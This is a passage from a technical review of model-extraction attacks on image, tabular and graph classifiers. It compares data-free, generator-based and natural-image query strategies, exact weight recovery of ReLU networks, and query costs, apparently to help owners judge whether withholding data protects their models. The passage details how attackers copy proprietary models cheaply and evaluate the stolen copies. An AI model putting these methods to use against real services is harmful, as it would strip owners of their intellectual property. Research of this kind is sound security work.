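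### What the queries cost

The best labels-only attack in the table that starts from random weights reaches 89.3% with 8 million queries. Oliynyk and colleagues' pre-trained substitute did about as well with labels only and 45,000 related photographs. The attack without photographs used nearly 180 times as many queries, though the two attacks also differed in their victims and starting weights. At $0.001 per query, the attack with photographs would cost $45 and the one without would cost $8,000, more than three times what Shafran and colleagues allow for labelling the CIFAR-10 training set honestly.

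When the model runs on the attacker's own device, the extra queries take only time. Daily limits on a paid service help less than they might because, according to both Kariyappa and colleagues and *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, attackers are likely to spread their queries over many accounts.

An attacker who only wants to cause errors may need far fewer queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SCME*, trained a substitute for a CIFAR-10 classifier using at most 100,000 generated queries and only the labels the victim returned. About 91% of the adversarial examples they made on the substitute caused the victim to misclassify them. When they aimed for a particular wrong class, the success rate was only 14% to 17%, not far above the 11% expected if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The substitute evidently gave little control over which error the victim made,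 and a high rate of untargeted errors is not evidence of an accurate copy.

### Exact recovery of small networks

For some networks an attacker can dispense with both natural data and a generator, and compute the weights themselves. This works because of the ReLU, a common component that outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. A network with one layer of such neurons computes

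f(x) = Σ_j a_j · max(0, w_j · x + b_j) + c

As an invented example, take a network with two inputs and one neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1)

The output is zero wherever 2x₁ − x₂ is below 1, and 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 3 everywhere else. An attacker who moves along a straight line through the input space will find a corner where the flat part meets the slope. Small steps on either side of the corner show that the slopes change from (0, 0) to (6, −3), which gives the neuron's weights up to a scale factor. The position of the corner gives the constant. The scale factor does not matter, because 3 · max(0, t) is the same as max(0, 3t).

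A larger network has a set of corners for each neuron, and the attacker can work out one neuron at a time. In a network with several layers, the attacker recovers the first layer and then each deeper layer in turn. The inputs can be arbitrary lists of numbers, since a corner reveals the same weights wherever the attacker finds it.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used about 3 million queries to recover a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters. The copy's output differed from the victim's by less than one part in 30 million on any input. When MAZE appeared the same year, Kariyappa and colleagues had dismissed exact recovery as limited to networks with a single layer of 20 neurons. The cryptanalytic attack requires very precise numerical outputs, which few services return. By 2025, however, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had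 recovered nearly a million parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers from its labels alone, by tracing the shape of the boundaries between classes.

These results show that an attacker can, in principle, copy a network almost perfectly without natural data. They apply to plain ReLU networks, however. A standard ResNet-34 has over 20 million parameters and a more complicated structure, and networks built from smooth functions have no corners to find. According to theoretical work cited by Sanyal and colleagues, extraction is inevitable once the attacker can make enough queries. But Zhao and colleagues judge current theory insufficient to quantify the limits of extraction, so it is of little help to an owner trying to predict how many queries would be enough for a particular large model.

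### Larger images, tables and graphs

Extraction with generated queries was once much harder when the victim had more classes. On CIFAR-100, with 10 million queries and labels only, DFMS-HL reached 43.6% accuracy when it started from drawn shapes and 72.8% when it started from CIFAR-10 photographs, against a victim with 78.5%. Starting from natural images added 29 points, compared with fewer than eight on CIFAR-10. Two years later, CaBaGE used no images and reached 64.5% with labels only and 76.0% with probabilities, the latter 1.6 points below its victim. A hundred classes are therefore no longer a serious obstacle for an attacker who gets probabilities and can make 10 million queries.

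There is little evidence beyond that. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64 × 64 pixel images, CaBaGE's copy of a victim with 59.3% accuracy reached just 15.4%, though with only 2 million queries. Image classifiers more often use 224 × 224 images, which have 150,528 values each, 49 times as many as in CIFAR-10. A random direction in that space captures about a seventh as much of the true gradient as one in CIFAR-10's, so attacks that estimate it should need many more queries. Methods that rely on the substitute's gradient avoid this difficulty, but their generators still have to learn from scratch what a useful large image looks like. *DiMEx* avoids that by using a pre-trained diffusion model, and typically limits the attack to fewer than 100,000 queries.

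*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes data-free extraction as no longer confined to images. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on a census network showed that this is true of small models for tabular data, such as loan applications or patient records. *TabKD* (2026) questions whether the generator methods carry over to tables. The columns of a table mix different kinds of value, and many of the best models for tables are ensembles of decision trees. A tree's output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold, so small changes to the input usually reveal nothing. A 2025 attack called TabExtractor does not need gradients, but according to *TabKD* it does not cover combinations of columns systematically. With many columns, its generator may produce much the same record repeatedly.

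Attacks without natural data have done better on graphs, such as networks of scientific papers linked by citations. The generator has to invent both each item's properties and the links between items, as *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) explains. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) compared attacks with and without data and found the data-free ones competitive on most datasets. On three additional graphs, chosen to be larger or to have links between unlike items, they typically came within five percentage points of the best attacks that had data. One data-free method did badly on two densely linked product networks. *GraphIP-Bench* attributes the successes to tasks where the invented queries happen to cover all the labels well. An attacker without data could not easily check this in advance.

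An attacker copying a graph model, however, may be able to use public graphs instead of generating queries. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025), the attacker did not know which datasets a large pre-trained graph model had been trained on and queried it with other public graphs. The best copy came close to the victim model's accuracy and exceeded it on one citation network.

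## Pre-trained image generators and attacks from one real image per class

An attacker can download a generator already trained on natural images instead of using queries to train one from random weights. Most attacks of this kind use Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model. It is a diffusion model, which means it was trained to remove noise added to pictures. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps, guided by a written description called a prompt. Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, so it can draw a plausible stop sign when prompted for one.

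Pre-trained image generators challenge the case for withholding seed data, which help an attacker by showing which inputs the victim model handles. A public generator can already produce much of the range of ordinary photographs, so the attacker only has to steer it towards the relevant kind. A class name, a single real picture or the victim's own answers may be enough to do this. Owners who withhold their own photographs still cannot withdraw those used to train the generator.

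*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* lists one such attack, LCA, among data-free methods. The attacker needs no natural images, but the generator's developers trained it on a very large number of them.

### Prompts made from class names

In *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation* (2023; journal version 2025), Hondru and Ionescu assume an attacker who has no real images but knows the names of the victim's classes. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the attacker generates 5,000 images with prompts such as "a photo of a dog". The attacker can send the victim only a limited number of these images, from one to 4,096 per class.

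The attacker can use two techniques to get more from these queries. The first is to favour images near the centre of their class in the substitute's feature space, since the victim is more likely to mislabel unusual ones. The second is to label each unqueried image according to its five nearest queried neighbours, discard it if that label contradicts the prompt, and train the substitute on the remaining images as well as the queried ones. With eight queries per class, the two techniques together raised a small substitute's agreement with the victim from 29.4% to 43.7%, but with 4,096 they raised it only from 66.3% to 67.8%.

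Each generated image comes with a class name, so the attacker could also train a classifier without querying the victim. Hondru and Ionescu tested this with a larger substitute. The figures show agreement with the victim.

| Images or queries per class | Labels from the prompts, no queries | Full attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 26.6% |
| 8 | 8.1% | 43.1% |
| 64 | 10.7% | 54.1% |
| 512 | 37.5% | 61.9% |
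| 4,096 | 52.7% | 75.4% |

They conclude that querying the victim is necessary, but the rows are not a fair comparison. The classifier trained without queries used only as many images as the first column lists, while the full attack also used the thousands of images it had not sent to the victim. Labels from prompts require no queries, so an attacker who ignored the victim would use all the images and reach about 52.7%. The full attack exceeds that only somewhere between 32 and 64 queries per class. Even 52.7% may be too low, because several other results in that column are no better than guessing among ten classes, which suggests poor training. Still, poor training probably doesn't explain all of the full attack's lead of nearly 23 points at 4,096 queries per class.

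The attack's performance also depended on the generator. With images from GLIDE, another public model, the attack did better than Knockoff Nets with CIFAR-100 photographs at every budget. With images from Stable Diffusion, it did worse than Knockoff Nets between 32 and 1,024 queries per class. The GLIDE images were also statistically closer to the real CIFAR-10 photographs.

### How Stealix turns one image into prompts

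A class name can be a poor guide to the kind of images the victim model was trained on. For example, EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images showing ten kinds of land use, has a class called "River". An attacker who asks a generator for a photo of a river will probably get a view from the bank, which looks very different from a satellite image.

*Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the class name with one real image per class. The attacker doesn't need to know how to write prompts and sees only the victim's top label. Zhuang and colleagues consider this realistic because the likely attacker is a competitor with a little data of its own. Each round of the attack has three steps.

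The attacker first fits a prompt to the seed image, using a public vision-language model that turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers. A picture and a text that describes it get lists pointing in similar directions. For a class c, an image x and a prompt p, the loss is

1 − cos(I(x), T(p)) if V(x) = c

max(0, cos(I(x), T(p))) if V(x) ≠ c

where V(x) is the victim's label, and I(x) and T(p) are the lists for the image and the prompt. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising the loss moves the prompt towards images that the victim assigns to c and away from those it assigns to other classes. In the first round there is only the seed image. Later, the attacker adds one generated image that the victim accepted as c and one that it rejected.

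Next, the generator makes ten images from the prompt, and the attacker sends them to the victim. The prompt's score, which Zhuang and colleagues call prompt consistency, is the share of these images that the victim assigns to class c. The attacker also trains the substitute on these images and their labels, so scoring takes no extra queries.

In the third step, a genetic algorithm produces new combinations of seed, accepted and rejected images, and the attacker fits new prompts to them. The algorithm keeps the combination with the highest score, mixes parts of other high-scoring ones and replaces some images at random. With 500 queries per class, the attacker can try 50 prompts per class.

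The victim's answers can correct a misleading seed. In PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the seed for the class "person" also contained a prominent dog. The first prompt produced dogs, and the victim classified none of them as a person. After the attacker used a dog picture as the rejected image, a later prompt scored 100%. Both prompts were strings of mostly unrelated words and fragments.

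A prompt with a high score may still produce images unlike the victim's training data, because the victim may classify such images with high confidence. Zhuang and colleagues compared generated and real images using the victim's internal features. On all four of their main datasets, prompts with higher scores gave images closer to the real ones, with rank correlations between score and distance from −0.63 to −0.88. An attacker could not make this comparison, but the result supports using the score as a guide.

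### Results with 500 queries per class

Zhuang and colleagues compared Stealix with several other attacks using EuroSAT, PASCAL VOC, CIFAR-10 and ten classes of DomainNet, whose images range from photographs to clip art and sketches. The victim models returned only labels. Every attack in the table had 500 queries per class, except DFME, which had two million.

| Source of the queries | EuroSAT | PASCAL VOC | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet |
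|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealix: one seed per class | 65.9% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| DA-Fusion: one seed per class | 59.0% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| Real Guidance: class name and one seed per class | 51.2% | 24.0% | 27.4% | 31.9% |
| Hondru and Ionescu: class name | 39.2% | 25.7% | 27.1% | 27.3% |
| Knockoff Nets: unrelated images | 40.1% | 22.3% | 24.4% | 39.3% |
| DFME: generator trained from scratch | 11.1% | 6.6% | 23.7% | 18.5% |
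| Victim's own training images | 95.6% | 34.6% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| *Accuracy of the victim itself* | 98.2% | 82.7% | 93.8% | 83.9% |

Zhuang and colleagues adapted DA-Fusion and Real Guidance, two methods for making extra training images, for model extraction. DA-Fusion and Stealix both learn a description from the seed image, but only Stealix uses the victim model's outputs to improve it.

Stealix's much-quoted gain of 22.2 points is its lead over Real Guidance on CIFAR-10. Its lead over the next-best attack was 14.3 points on PASCAL VOC, 9.1 on DomainNet and 6.9 on EuroSAT. The largest gain came on CIFAR-10, which is odd because class names such as "dog" and "truck" should work well as prompts there. The reason seems to be that 50 different prompts produce more varied images than a fixed prompt, which gives the attacker many similar dogs. On a measure of how much of the real data's range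 the generated images cover, Stealix scored 0.76 and Real Guidance 0.40.

Much of the gain comes from the victim's feedback. When Zhuang and colleagues fitted prompts only to the seed and never revised them, accuracy fell by about 6 points on EuroSAT, 9 on DomainNet, 13 on PASCAL VOC and 16 on CIFAR-10.

On the satellite images, they also tested whether a better description would be enough. They showed each seed and its class name to another vision-language model, which stood in for a human attacker, and asked it for a prompt. Its prompts included sensible phrases such as "aerial view", yet the victim put only 41.0% of the resulting images in the intended class, compared with 73.7% for Stealix. The substitute reached 55.2% accuracy, 10.7 points below Stealix's. For the class "Residential", the prompt "an aerial view of a residential area" scored just 8.8%. A human attacker could revise a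 prompt after seeing such a result, so this test may understate how well hand-written prompts work.

Another test used a popular public classifier that separates sexually explicit images from safe ones. Its training data were private, as they would be for a victim that relies on withholding data as a defence. With one seed per class and 1,000 queries, Stealix's substitute reached 73.0% accuracy, against the victim's 92.0%. Real Guidance's substitute reached 50.0%, the same as guessing, because the generator did not produce explicit images from the class name. The test set had only 200 images, so the figures are uncertain by several points, but the seed clearly gave the attacker information that the class name did not.

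### How strong the copies are

None of these copies would make a good rival product. Copies made with the victim's own images were much better on every dataset except PASCAL VOC.

However, the experiments probably understate what an attacker with a public generator could achieve, because the substitutes seem to have started from random weights. The PASCAL VOC victim started from ImageNet weights and reached 82.7%, while a substitute trained on all 1,464 of the victim's images reached only 34.6%. An attacker who can download Stable Diffusion can also download ImageNet weights, and Oliynyk and colleagues' pre-trained substitute reached 69.4% on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 generated images.

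The same difference may explain why the two papers report such different results for the same method. Hondru and Ionescu report 61.9% agreement on CIFAR-10 with 512 queries per class and a pre-trained substitute, whereas Zhuang and colleagues got 27.1% accuracy when they ran the method with 500 queries per class. The measures, victims and generators also differ, but the gap is large enough that the 22.2-point gain is not a reliable estimate of how much better one seed is than a class name. Stealix's advantage could be smaller if all the substitutes started from pre-trained weights.

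The comparison with Knockoff Nets is also less demanding than it looks, because the attacker sent satellite images to the CIFAR-10 victim and CIFAR-10 photographs to the others, instead of sampling from a broad collection such as ImageNet. Even so, the attack using CIFAR-10 photographs was the second best on DomainNet, ahead of every method with a public generator except Stealix.

The benefit over training a generator from scratch is much clearer. With labels only, CaBaGE reached 26.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 250,000 queries, about half of what Stealix reached with 5,000. At $0.001 per query, Stealix's queries would cost $5. The attack also needs little computing. On EuroSAT, the whole attack took 6.3 hours on one graphics processor.

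Zhuang and colleagues also found that DFME became less accurate when they rounded its images to the brightness levels of ordinary image files. With probabilities and 20 million queries, DFME copied their CIFAR-10 victim to 87.4% accuracy, close to the published result. Rounding reduced this to 76.4%, because it can erase the tiny changes that DFME uses to estimate gradients. Rounding doesn't harm Stealix in this way, because Stealix uses whole images and labels.

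Substitutes were also more accurate when trained with the victim's labels than with the classes the attacker intended the images to show. When Zhuang and colleagues trained substitutes on DA-Fusion's images, accuracy on EuroSAT was 59.0% with the victim's labels and 29.9% with the intended classes. On the other datasets, the victim's labels raised accuracy by 6 to 11 points. Evidently, many generated images do not show what the attacker intended, and the victim's answers correct their labels. Human annotators could also correct them, but 5,000 labels would cost $240 at the 4.8 cents per label implied by Shafran and colleagues' estimate.

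### The number and choice of seed images

Stealix shows that one real image per class can be enough to start an attack. Zhuang and colleagues used one image per class throughout, so their results don't show how much more images would help an attacker, or how much an owner would gain by withholding the rest if attackers already have one. Comparing Stealix with attacks that start without such images doesn't isolate the value of the first image either, because the attacks also differ in how they use the victim model's outputs.

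Indirect evidence suggests that a seed image can be quite unrepresentative as long as the victim assigns it to the right class. On DomainNet, the seed came from one randomly chosen style, so an attacker might start with a sketch of an object that the victim also recognises in photographs and clip art. The substitute still reached 48.4% across all six styles. The picture with the dog also supports this. Zhuang and colleagues repeated every experiment three times but did not compare good seeds with bad ones.

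An attacker can easily find one image per class of everyday objects, but this could be hard if some of the victim's classes seldom occur outside the owner's premises.

### Searching the generator without prompts

*DiMEx*, a January 2026 paper by Thesia and Suthar, needs neither seeds nor class names. It keeps Stable Diffusion's weights fixed and searches among the 16,384 numbers from which the model produces an image. To make the search manageable, the attacker varies a much shorter list of numbers and expands it with a fixed random matrix. The search looks for images that maximise

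H = −Σ_i p_i · log p_i

where p_i is the victim's probability for class i. H is the entropy of the answer, and it is largest when the victim is equally unsure about all classes. Such images should lie near the boundaries between classes. The attacker also queries small variations of each promising image, so that the substitute learns how the answer changes around it.

The paper compares this with DFME and with Knockoff Nets using natural images. The figures below show agreement when the attacker receives only labels, and each cell gives the results after 2,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries.

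| Victim's task | *DiMEx* | Knockoff Nets | DFME |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 52.1%, 81.5%, 92.4% | 45.2%, 68.4%, 91.2% | 35.6%, 75.2%, 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5%, 68.9%, 83.1% | 35.4%, 55.2%, 79.2% | 25.1%, 62.3%, 85.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 55.4%, 86.3%, 96.1% | 42.1%, 75.4%, 96.8% | 38.2%, 82.1%, 97.2% |
| Larger photographs (STL-10) | 45.2%, 71.4%, 80.8% | 41.5%, 62.1%, 81.2% | 12.4%, 35.6%, 79.4% |
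| CIFAR-100 | 20.0%, 45.0%, 59.4% | 15.0%, 35.0%, 55.0% | 5.0%, 18.0%, 40.0% |

DiMEx led on every task at 2,000 and 10,000 queries. By 100,000, at least one of the other two attacks had overtaken it on every task except CIFAR-100. If these figures are right, a pre-trained generator mainly saves the queries that a new one would waste early on, and its advantage disappears once the attacker can make more queries.

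There are strong reasons to doubt these results, though. In the table, DFME reaches 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 queries, using labels alone. Zhuang and colleagues measured 23.7% accuracy for the same attack with labels alone and 200 times as many queries, and DFME's method of estimating gradients is not expected to work with labels. *DiMEx* does not explain the difference. Its own search has a similar problem, because the published algorithm maximises only entropy, and a bare label has no entropy. The results with probabilities at least fit the method. With them, DiMEx reached 58.3% on CIFAR-10 after 2,000 queries and 88.5% after 100,000. Until someone reproduces the work, it is better evidence that the approach is plausible than of how well it performs.

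### Fields that the generator does not cover

House numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects are common on the web, so they are an easy test of whether a public generator can replace seed data. *DiMEx* does not test its attack on medical images.

Zhuang and colleagues ran such a test by attacking a classifier that distinguishes tumours from healthy tissue in microscope images and another that grades diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. The generator could not produce convincing images of retinas from any of the prompts. The budget was again 500 queries per class, with two million for DFME.

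| Source of the queries | Tissue | Retinas |
|---|---|---|
| Stealix | 62.2% | 58.0% |
| Real Guidance | 61.8% | 56.1% |
| Knockoff Nets with CIFAR-10 photographs | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| DFME | 50.0% | 46.1% |
| Victim's own training images | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| *Accuracy of the victim itself* | 91.2% | 61.7% |

Stealix still came first, but barely ahead of Real Guidance. Guessing scores 50% on the tissue task, so Stealix's substitute kept only about 30% of the victim's advantage over guessing, compared with 63% on the satellite images. The retina task does little to separate good attacks from poor ones, because the victim itself scored only 61.7%. Stealix's substitute reached 94% of that accuracy, but DFME's images, which were little more than noise, still produced a substitute with 46.1%, and photographs of cars and animals produced one with 56.1%. Some grades are probably so much more common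 than others that a model can score well by favouring them.

These results suggest that Stealix does much better than prompting with class names when the generator can produce the right images but the attacker does not know which prompt would produce them. If the generator cannot produce those images, a better prompt does not help. In *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) similarly describe extraction in general as highly inefficient when data from the victim's task are unavailable, even with a much larger budget.

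A poor statistical match between generated and real images does not always stop an attack. Hondru and Ionescu also attacked a classifier of facial expressions, and their generated faces scored 174 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. Their food images scored 31 and their CIFAR-10 images scored 36 to 47. Their attack on the facial expression classifier still did better than the four other attacks they tested, although this is weak evidence of how good the copy was in absolute terms.

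An attacker may also be able to partly copy a specialised model without images from its field. Zhuang's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, describes an attack on a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. The attacker slightly alters CIFAR-100 pictures so that the victim describes a wider range of abnormalities in them. The substitute starts as a public model that handles both images and text. Its score for the clinical content of its reports rose from 0.7 to 14.1 on one set of real X-rays and from 0.3 to 22.3 on another. When the attack started from random noise instead of pictures, the substitute scored zero on both. The substitute clearly learned something about radiology from pictures with no medical content, but it could hardly write such reports to begin with, so the higher scores do not mean its reports are fit for use.

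The medical results also come from only one generator, Stable Diffusion 2. Zhuang and colleagues expect their attack to improve as better public generators appear, and a generator trained on medical images could make retinal images as easy to produce as images of dogs. How well a medical model is protected from extraction therefore depends partly on what other holders of similar data release, including any generators trained on it.

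## What a natural query is worth beside a synthetic one

Experiments that compare different kinds of query rarely use the same number of each. Correia-Silva and colleagues compared 30,000 related images with three million mostly unrelated ones, and attackers using generated images have usually had millions of queries, while those using photographs had thousands. These results show what an attacker can achieve with each kind of input, but not how much a single photograph is worth.

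In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues gave every kind of input the same query budgets. They attacked three victims that return only labels. The CIFAR-10 victim with 93.61% accuracy, whose results appeared earlier, is a ResNet-34 trained from scratch. The other two are a ResNet-34 that started from ImageNet weights, with 97.14% accuracy, and a smaller network called SimpleNet, with 91.76%. They ran 180 attacks on each victim, combining three substitute architectures, three sources of images, five budgets from 1,000 to 45,000 queries and four ways of choosing the queries. They tested every substitute on the same 10,000 real photographs.

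Oliynyk and colleagues used original images from CIFAR-10, related ones from CINIC-10, and images that Stable Diffusion made from prompts based on the class names, such as "cat photo". They used over thirty prompts for birds, from cassowary to nuthatch. The attacker therefore knew the classes and could look at the images and adjust the prompts. For example, the researchers replaced "airplane" with "plane" because "airplane" always produced aircraft in flight. They made little other effort to improve the images, so a more careful attacker might do better.

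### The gap at equal budgets

The ResNet-18 substitute started from ImageNet weights, and the victim was trained from scratch. An earlier table lists the substitute's accuracies for budgets up to 20,000 queries. With 45,000 queries, the substitute reached 95.29% with original images, 89.43% with related ones and 77.10% with generated ones. The table below gives the differences in percentage points for randomly chosen queries.

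| Queries | Original over related | Related over generated | Original over generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 5.3 | 16.3 |
| 5,000 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 19.7 |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | 11.1 | 18.3 |
| 20,000 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 17.0 |
| 45,000 | 5.9 | 12.3 | 18.2 |

A larger budget did not help the attacker with generated images catch up. The attacker with related images closed nearly half of the initial gap, although any CIFAR-10 photographs left in CINIC-10 would have helped it. Against the other two victims, original images beat generated ones by 16 to 25 points. The gap was largest against the most accurate victim.

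The same results show how many related or generated images an attacker needs to replace one original image. A thousand original images gave 82.31% accuracy, which matched the 82.19% from 5,000 related images and was a better result than 45,000 generated ones gave. At that accuracy, one original image was worth about five related images and more than 45 generated ones. At higher accuracy, the attacker needed nine related images for each original, since matching 5,000 original images took 45,000 related ones.

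The experiment gives only a lower limit for generated images, because no budget reached 82.31%. Over the whole range, each doubling of the budget added about two points, and at that pace the attacker would need roughly 270,000 generated images to match 1,000 original ones. But the last increase, from 20,000 to 45,000, added only 0.7 points per doubling, and at that pace the attacker would need more than nine million. At $0.001 per query, the cost would be between $270 and $9,500, compared with $1 for the original images. Even the lower estimate, about 270 generated images per original image, is higher than the figure implied by Juuti and colleagues' results on MNIST, which was about 170 synthetic queries per real digit.

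### How pre-training hides part of the gap

When the attacker replaced the pre-trained ResNet-18 with a SimpleNet substitute trained from scratch, the accuracy gap between original and generated images was much larger. With 10,000 queries to the same victim, accuracy was 79.55% with original images and 43.02% with generated ones. The gap was still 23 points at 45,000 queries. SimpleNet reached 90.45% with 45,000 original images, so its small size doesn't explain the gap.

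Pre-training therefore seems to supply some of what generated images lack. Even so, each original image was worth more generated ones to the pre-trained substitute than to the one trained from scratch. The substitute trained from scratch reached 50.41% accuracy with 1,000 original images and needed between 10,000 and 20,000 generated images to match that, an exchange rate of 10 to 20 generated images per original. The rate was probably lower because a network with so much left to learn still improves quickly with more images of almost any kind. For an owner, the gap in accuracy is the better guide to how good a copy can get, while the exchange rate is more useful for estimating how many queries the attacker will need.

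### Why harder images made better queries

Oliynyk and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the complexity of the attacker's data. Generated images were the easiest to classify and CINIC-10 images the hardest. Substitutes trained on 1,000 images from one source and tested on other images from the same source reached an accuracy of 94.58% for generated images, about 82% for CIFAR-10 and 64.30% for CINIC-10.

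The substitute trained on CINIC-10 always did better on CIFAR-10 than on CINIC-10 itself. Training on hard images prepared it well for easier ones, whereas a substitute trained on easy generated images did poorly on real photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that related data more complex than the victim's training data produce better copies than simpler data do.

The prompts may have contributed to the problem. They included instructions to avoid cropped pictures, partial views, blurred backgrounds and, for most animals, close-ups. All of these occur in real photographs, so an attacker who excludes them to get cleaner pictures may also exclude what the substitute needs to learn.

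The evidence that complexity is the cause is thin, though. The experiment had one source harder than CIFAR-10 and one easier, and only the harder one consisted of photographs, so whether the images are real could matter more than how complex they are. Separating the two effects would require easy photographs or difficult generated images.

Another possible cause is that synthetic images cover the victim's data poorly. *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a paper on training one network from another's answers, measured the share of a CIFAR-10 model's training images that had at least one generated image nearby. The share was 0.29 for a standard GAN and 0.42 for the paper's improved generator, so both left more than half of the training images without a close match. These generators differ from Stable Diffusion, so the exact shares may not carry over to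 it.

### Judging a copy without real images

An attacker who can test a copy only on generated images will overestimate how well it performs. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, this happened with every victim and budget. ResNet-18 copies trained on generated images scored above 93% on other generated images, but between 66% and 79% on real photographs.

The attacker's own test was also unreliable for comparing copies, because it overestimated some more than others. Against the victim trained from scratch, the score on generated images rose by only half a point between 1,000 and 45,000 queries, while accuracy on real photographs rose by 11 points. Against the pre-trained victim, increasing the budget from 5,000 to 20,000 queries raised the attacker's own score from 96.92% to 97.58% but lowered accuracy on real photographs from 71.97% to 69.01%, so an attacker relying on that score would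 have chosen the worse copy.

An attacker with related images makes the opposite mistake and underestimates its copy. After 45,000 queries, the copy scored 71.02% on CINIC-10 and 89.43% on CIFAR-10. This attacker might abandon a good copy or pay for queries it no longer needs, but the CINIC-10 score did rise as the copy improved.

A small number of real test images would largely solve the problem. With 100 photographs, an attacker could measure an accuracy of 77% to within about eight points either way, which is enough to tell that copy from one with 95% accuracy. The photographs would not need true labels, because the attacker could send them to the victim and count how often the copy agrees with it. Ten photographs would leave a margin of about 26 points, so the one real image per class that Stealix needs would be a poor test set. To keep an attacker from judging a copy, an owner would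 have to withhold nearly all real examples, which is much harder than making large collections scarce.

Testing the stolen model can also add queries. The experiments report agreement on 5,000 held-out images, and an attacker can measure this only by sending those images to the victim. *I Stolenly Swear* (Oliynyk et al.) recommends including such images in the query budget. By that count, a 1,000-query attack that used this test would take 6,000 queries. The addition is the same for all three sources, so the gap between them doesn't change, but the smallest budgets look less impressive.

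### What active learning adds

Active learning means choosing the most informative queries instead of sending random ones. In the version tested here, the attacker first trains a substitute on a random batch. In each later round, it finds images whose predicted class would change after a very small alteration, sends a varied selection of them to the victim and retrains the substitute.

The copy of the victim trained from scratch on 10,000 generated images chosen in this way reached 78.51% accuracy, compared with 77.10% when trained on the full pool of 45,000. Many of the generated images evidently added nothing, and some may have done harm. Doubling the number of chosen images to 20,000 raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, so accuracy still levelled off even with better selection.

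Active learning did not reliably help at small query budgets. Across the three victims, it changed accuracy by between −1.6 and +2.2 points at 1,000 queries and between −2.1 and +3.3 at 5,000. At 10,000, it raised accuracy by 3.6 to 4.9 points. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that with few queries, the first batch is too small to train a substitute that can identify informative images.

An attacker with original images can also choose queries carefully. When attackers with original and generated images each used the best of the three strategies tested, the one with original images led by 14.5 points at 10,000 queries and by about 16 at the other budgets up to 20,000. Careful selection therefore helped the attacker with generated images more, but most of the gap remained.

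### Two readings of the same figures

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that data-free attacks do not need millions of queries. They list six earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers that used artificial images and only the victim's predicted labels, and each took over a million queries. Their result of 78.51% with 10,000 queries is better than three of these and nearly equal to a fourth, which used 20 million. The other two, DFMS-HL and DisGUIDE, did six and nine points better with 8 million queries each. The victim models differed, but it is hard to attribute such a large reduction in queries to that difference.

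These figures support conclusions only about attackers who can download a pre-trained generator and pre-trained weights, not about those who start with nothing. The substitute trained from scratch reached just 43.02% with 10,000 generated images, even though they came from Stable Diffusion. Most of the saving in queries seems to come from pre-training on photographs that other people collected.

A defender might point instead to the 18-point accuracy gap between original and generated images at 45,000 queries. The copy made with original images was wrong on 4.7% of photographs and the copy made with generated images on 22.9%, nearly five times as many. A customer would notice that difference, which supports the view that an attacker without photographs ends up with a much worse product, at least at budgets below the size of the victim's training set.

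But an owner gains those 18 points only by also keeping related photographs from the attacker. If the owner withheld only CIFAR-10, the attacker could still use CINIC-10, and the copy would be about six points worse. No owner can keep photographs of cats and trucks from an attacker, so the 18-point gap is of little practical use for this task.

An owner of a more specialised model can't assume that the gap would be 18 points either. Stable Diffusion generates the everyday objects of CIFAR-10 well, but it failed on retinas. A better generator or better prompts would reduce the gap, though. The experiment is good evidence that real images have an advantage, but it gives little indication of how large that advantage would be where withholding real images is feasible.

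### Comparisons on other data

The experiment did not test unrelated photographs, but Oliynyk and colleagues list earlier results for them. With labels only and about 8,000 to 12,000 unrelated photographs, the best copies scored around 75%, slightly below those from the paper's own attack with 10,000 generated images. With 30,000 photographs, most copies scored between 80% and 84%, somewhat above those from the same attack with 20,000 generated images. Some scores measure accuracy and others measure agreement with the victim, and the victims differ. Still, the results suggest that a generated picture of the right object is about as useful to an attacker as a real picture of something else.

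*Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger advantage for natural images over a generator trained from scratch. Using only the victim's predicted labels, and 5,000 images from outside its training data, the paper's best method copied a CIFAR-10 classifier to 74.9% accuracy. Dual Students, a data-free attack, reached 12.9% with 500,000 queries, barely better than guessing. On house numbers, the figures were 76.6% and 6.7%. Dual Students did worse despite having the larger query budget, but its original experiments used 20 million queries. The comparison is therefore a fairer test of generators on small budgets than of what they can eventually achieve.

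The same paper shows that the value of related images also varies. Raj and colleagues copied two medical classifiers using 5,000 public ultrasound images each. Copies of a gallbladder-cancer classifier with 90.2% accuracy scored between 62% and 77%, depending on the substitute and the method. Copies of a lung-disease classifier with 89.9% accuracy scored between 64% and 66%. The copies were therefore 13 to 28 points less accurate than the originals, compared with 11 points for the attacker who sent 5,000 CINIC-10 images. The paper does not test generated ultrasound images, so it does not show whether the real ones worked better.

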